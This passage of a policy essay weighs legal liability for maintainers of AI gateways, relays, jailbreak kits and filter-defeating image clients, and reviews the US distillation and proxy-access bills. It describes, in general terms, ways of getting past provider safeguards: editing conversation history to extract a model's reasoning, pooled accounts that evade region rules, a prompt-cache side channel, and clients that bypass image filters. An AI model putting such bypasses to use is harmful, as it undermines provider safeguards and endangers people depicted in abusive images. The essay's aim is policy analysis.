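A tool ban should not apply, because the gateway's design hasn't changed. But section 1201 also has a test based on a tool's commercially significant uses, and a ban with the same test might make the gateway unlawful only because its customers had changed. A legislature should leave that test out. Under the safe harbour, the maintainer would stay protected by answering reports and maintaining secure settings, which seems fair.

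The maintainer's next actions matter more than the scan. Adding a feature that disguises resellers' traffic would be good evidence of intent, because the companies are already allowed to connect and so don't need it.

The evidence about real gateways is weaker than what this imagined scan would provide. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the reseller services they studied ran on open-source systems such as OneAPI. That doesn't show what share of those systems' installations belong to resellers, which could be tiny if thousands of companies run them privately.

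### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study accident law often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For stolen keys, that is seldom the maintainer. The keys' owners can set spending limits, and providers can check with a customer whose bill jumps overnight. Account sellers know where their accounts came from, and operators can at least ask where the keys or accounts they use came from. A maintainer could add the same question to the program, but a thief would answer it falsely.

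Providers are in the best position to stop region evasion and distillation, because they see the traffic and control the service. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October 2026. One prevents users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that had helped some extract the model's reasoning. The change may inconvenience developers with a legitimate reason to edit a conversation.

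Maintainers can fix flaws in their own code more cheaply than anyone else can. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. Providers temporarily store the work done on the start of a long prompt and charge less when the same text arrives again. When customers shared a credential on any of these gateways, one customer could detect that another had recently sent a particular text. For instance, a company that had obtained a confidential document could learn that someone else on the same gateway was using it.

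Sun and colleagues estimate that keeping customers' private text separate would raise costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. A maintainer can build that separation into the program once, while thousands of operators would otherwise have to find the problem themselves, so it is a sensible duty for a safe harbour to require. But it protects only a relay's customers, not the provider or the victims of customers' misuse, and it doesn't stop dishonest operators, who can alter the program. Wu and colleagues found relays reporting thousands of extra tokens, and the operators were the natural people to hold responsible for that.

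To help prevent abusive images, the provider can improve its filter and the client's maintainer can leave out the code that defeats it, both with little effort. The law should avoid letting both escape liability by blaming someone else. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) points out that a model's creator could argue that a user who bypassed its safeguards broke the causal link to the harm. The client's maintainer can make the same argument about the user. If both arguments succeed, the victim can sue only the user, who may be anonymous.

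*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes letting developers use this argument only when the jailbreak was sophisticated. Under that rule, if a simple jailbreak prompt still worked on a provider's model a year after someone published it, the provider would have trouble blaming that person.

### Anonymous maintainers, forks and lawful users

A liability rule deters only people who think a court can reach them. Zhang and colleagues found a valid Chinese business registration for just one of the 17 reseller services they studied. Those services were run by operators rather than tool maintainers, but a pseudonymous maintainer abroad is just as hard to sue. A tougher rule would therefore mostly affect developers who use their real names, and many of them write gateways or research tools. A safe harbour would at least give maintainers a reason to publish a contact address, though few people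 who write tools for thieves would do so.

Forks weaken deterrence but don't eliminate it. A judgment against sub2api's maintainer would leave thousands of forks online, but fewer skilled people would maintain a relay if they risked being sued. A jailbreak prompt needs no maintenance until the provider fixes the flaw it exploits, so liability achieves little unless it deters people from publishing the prompt in the first place.

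Broad rules would also affect many lawful users. Sun and colleagues' search found 29 open-source relays and gateways. They also cite OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests to many companies' models, discloses its routes, and reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month. A company of that size can pay lawyers and would probably survive a new rule, so not all of its customers are at risk. But its figures show that sending requests through an intermediary is now common, and a vaguely worded law could affect much of that traffic.

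Ramakrishnan explains that liability for all misuse can suppress a technology whose benefits exceed its harms, because the maker must pay for the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a free gateway saves 1,000 companies $500 a year each, and thieves use it to cause $50,000 of losses. Society gains $450,000 overall, but a maintainer who earns nothing and has to pay the $50,000 will stop offering the gateway.

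One reply is that governments could subsidise useful work and still hold developers liable for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular features. A funded maintainer would still remove any feature likely to attract a lawsuit, even if most people used it lawfully. Ramakrishnan is writing about companies that earn money from their models, so the argument is stronger for volunteers, who earn nothing from their tools. It does not support complete immunity, though. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law because courts can limit the duty of care to suit the activity.

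### The case for liability

The best argument for holding maintainers liable is that programs are easy to copy. An expert may take weeks to write a client that reliably defeats an image filter, but anybody can install a copy in minutes. If 5,000 people do, most of them could not have written it themselves, and victims cannot sue them all. Even victims who win compensation cannot delete a picture from strangers' phones. Deterring the person who writes the client could therefore prevent more harm than suing any single user.

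Somebody else may publish a similar client anyway. When OpenCode removed its Claude subscription login, another programmer restored it with a plugin within hours. But many honest programmers wanted that login, and far fewer will risk their reputation to restore a button that undresses people in photographs. Even a delay of a few months gives the provider time to improve its filter.

This argument is strong when the safeguard prevents serious harm and few lawful users need the tool. It is weaker for relays, which make monitoring harder but leave the provider's filters working.

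### Private terms with the force of law

Providers write their own terms, which protect their prices and sales regions as well as other people. If the law banned every tool that defeats a safeguard, providers could in effect decide what programmers may publish. For example, Anthropic has a rule against using Claude subscriptions in other companies' products. Once Anthropic enforced it with a technical check, a broad ban would have made a hobbyist's alternative client unlawful, even though the client threatened only Anthropic's income. Providers could also use such a ban to keep out competing products, much as Lexmark tried to do with toner cartridges.

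Contract law already gives providers a claim against customers who accept their terms and break them. A broad tool ban would apply those terms to people who never agreed to them. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court kept the main US hacking statute from criminalizing a similar range of rule-breaking, and such a ban would bring back much of that problem.

Legislators should also hesitate before treating providers mainly as victims of copying. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) notes that media organisations, artists and others are suing American AI companies for training models on their work without permission or payment. Those lawsuits are a reason not to give AI companies stronger rights over their output than other creators have over their work, though they don't excuse stealing an API key.

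### Bills on distillation and proxy access

Two bills in Congress would impose federal sanctions for breaking some of the providers' terms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) targets "model extraction attacks", in which somebody extracts a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model. Breaking a provider's term against such training is enough to meet the definition.

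The House bill also covers a "fraudulent account network provider", meaning a person or organisation outside the United States that deliberately supplies accounts to users whom an AI provider's location rules exclude. The definition covers anyone who creates, keeps or sells such accounts, or who "otherwise provides access" to them. The users must be in, or have certain links to, China, Russia or another country that the government designates, or be carrying out extraction attacks themselves.

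The government would have to identify the attackers and account networks that meet its criteria, and the President could then freeze their property in the United States. A committee of officials would also vote on whether to add those who carried out or facilitated extraction attacks to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations.

An account seller could face the asset freeze without any connection to distillation. If a shop in Beijing knowingly sold a local student access to Claude for homework, the shop would meet the definition because Anthropic doesn't sell there. Anthropic's choice of where to sell would therefore determine whether the shop risked federal sanctions.

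The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April 2026, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's version, the *BLADE Act* (2026), was introduced in August. Its definitions are nearly identical, but it would require the President to freeze the property and officials to make the Entity List additions. The President could exempt someone by certifying to Congress that the exemption was in the national interest. Neither bill appears to have become law. Zhou reports that, as of October 2026, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight model company on the Entity List over distillation.

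Neither bill mentions publishing software. A maintainer who only publishes relay code probably does not provide access to accounts, although an official could argue that "otherwise provides access" covers a program built to pool them. A maintainer in China who ran a public demonstration server full of accounts would be a much clearer target. American citizens and permanent residents fall outside both definitions. So would most maintainers in, say, Germany, unless they worked under the direction of a company in a listed country or carried out an extraction attack themselves.

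Both bills exempt anyone who creates or transmits location information to let people in the listed countries use the internet for free expression. That exception should protect many developers of virtual private networks, but it would not protect anyone who also supplies accounts.

Government sanctions could affect a maintainer well beyond what a civil judgment would, because American code hosts and sponsors would have to ask whether they could still deal with that person at all. A legislature that wants to leave publishing alone should explicitly exclude it in the definition. Without that exclusion, officials could count toolmakers as enablers, and IAPS asks the White House to state which legal powers it would use against attackers "and their enablers". Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill's aim but wants changes so that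 it does not discourage legitimate research.

Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides have proposed a milder law, the AI Cyber Defense Act. CyberScoop reports that it would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models. As reported, the bill would help providers, who can prevent distillation more easily than maintainers can, and would not make toolmakers liable.

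### Protecting people more than prices

Safeguards against grave harm deserve more legal protection than pricing rules because the people harmed when a safeguard fails are less able to protect themselves. A provider that loses subscription income can change its prices, close accounts or sue its customers. A woman shown in a fake nude picture may never have dealt with the provider and has no comparable options.

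The two kinds of safeguard can overlap. A single login check may protect a provider's revenue, keep out a banned abuser and enforce a regional rule that the provider defends on security grounds. Maldonado lists three concerns about distillation, of which only the first is mainly commercial: foreign competitors benefit from research they did not pay for, adversaries may put the extracted capabilities to military or intelligence use, and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Since a provider can describe almost any restriction as a safety measure, the legislature should name the harms itself.

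A narrow ban could cover tools designed mainly to make child sexual abuse images, sexual images of real people without their consent, or weapons capable of killing many people. The claimant would have to prove that purpose from the tool's design, settings or promotion. Britain's proposed offence for AI image generators takes this approach to child abuse images. The Cicero Institute's *AI Model Bill* (2025), a think tank's draft for American states, would make it an offence to develop or distribute AI applications intended for making or spreading such material. Neither proposal depends on a provider's terms.

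The ban would still need an exception for safety testing. A kit that checks whether models refuse to help with biological weapons has to contain requests for that help, so a court could mistake its purpose. Like the safe harbours proposed for researchers, the exception should depend on conduct, such as warning providers and withholding the most dangerous answers.

The intent rule would still apply to general jailbreak kits and account-sharing relays, even though a few of their users might cause terrible harm. A legislature could close that gap only by banning most of the tools that researchers use to test models. Providers can reduce the danger with less harm to research by fixing the flaws that published kits reveal.
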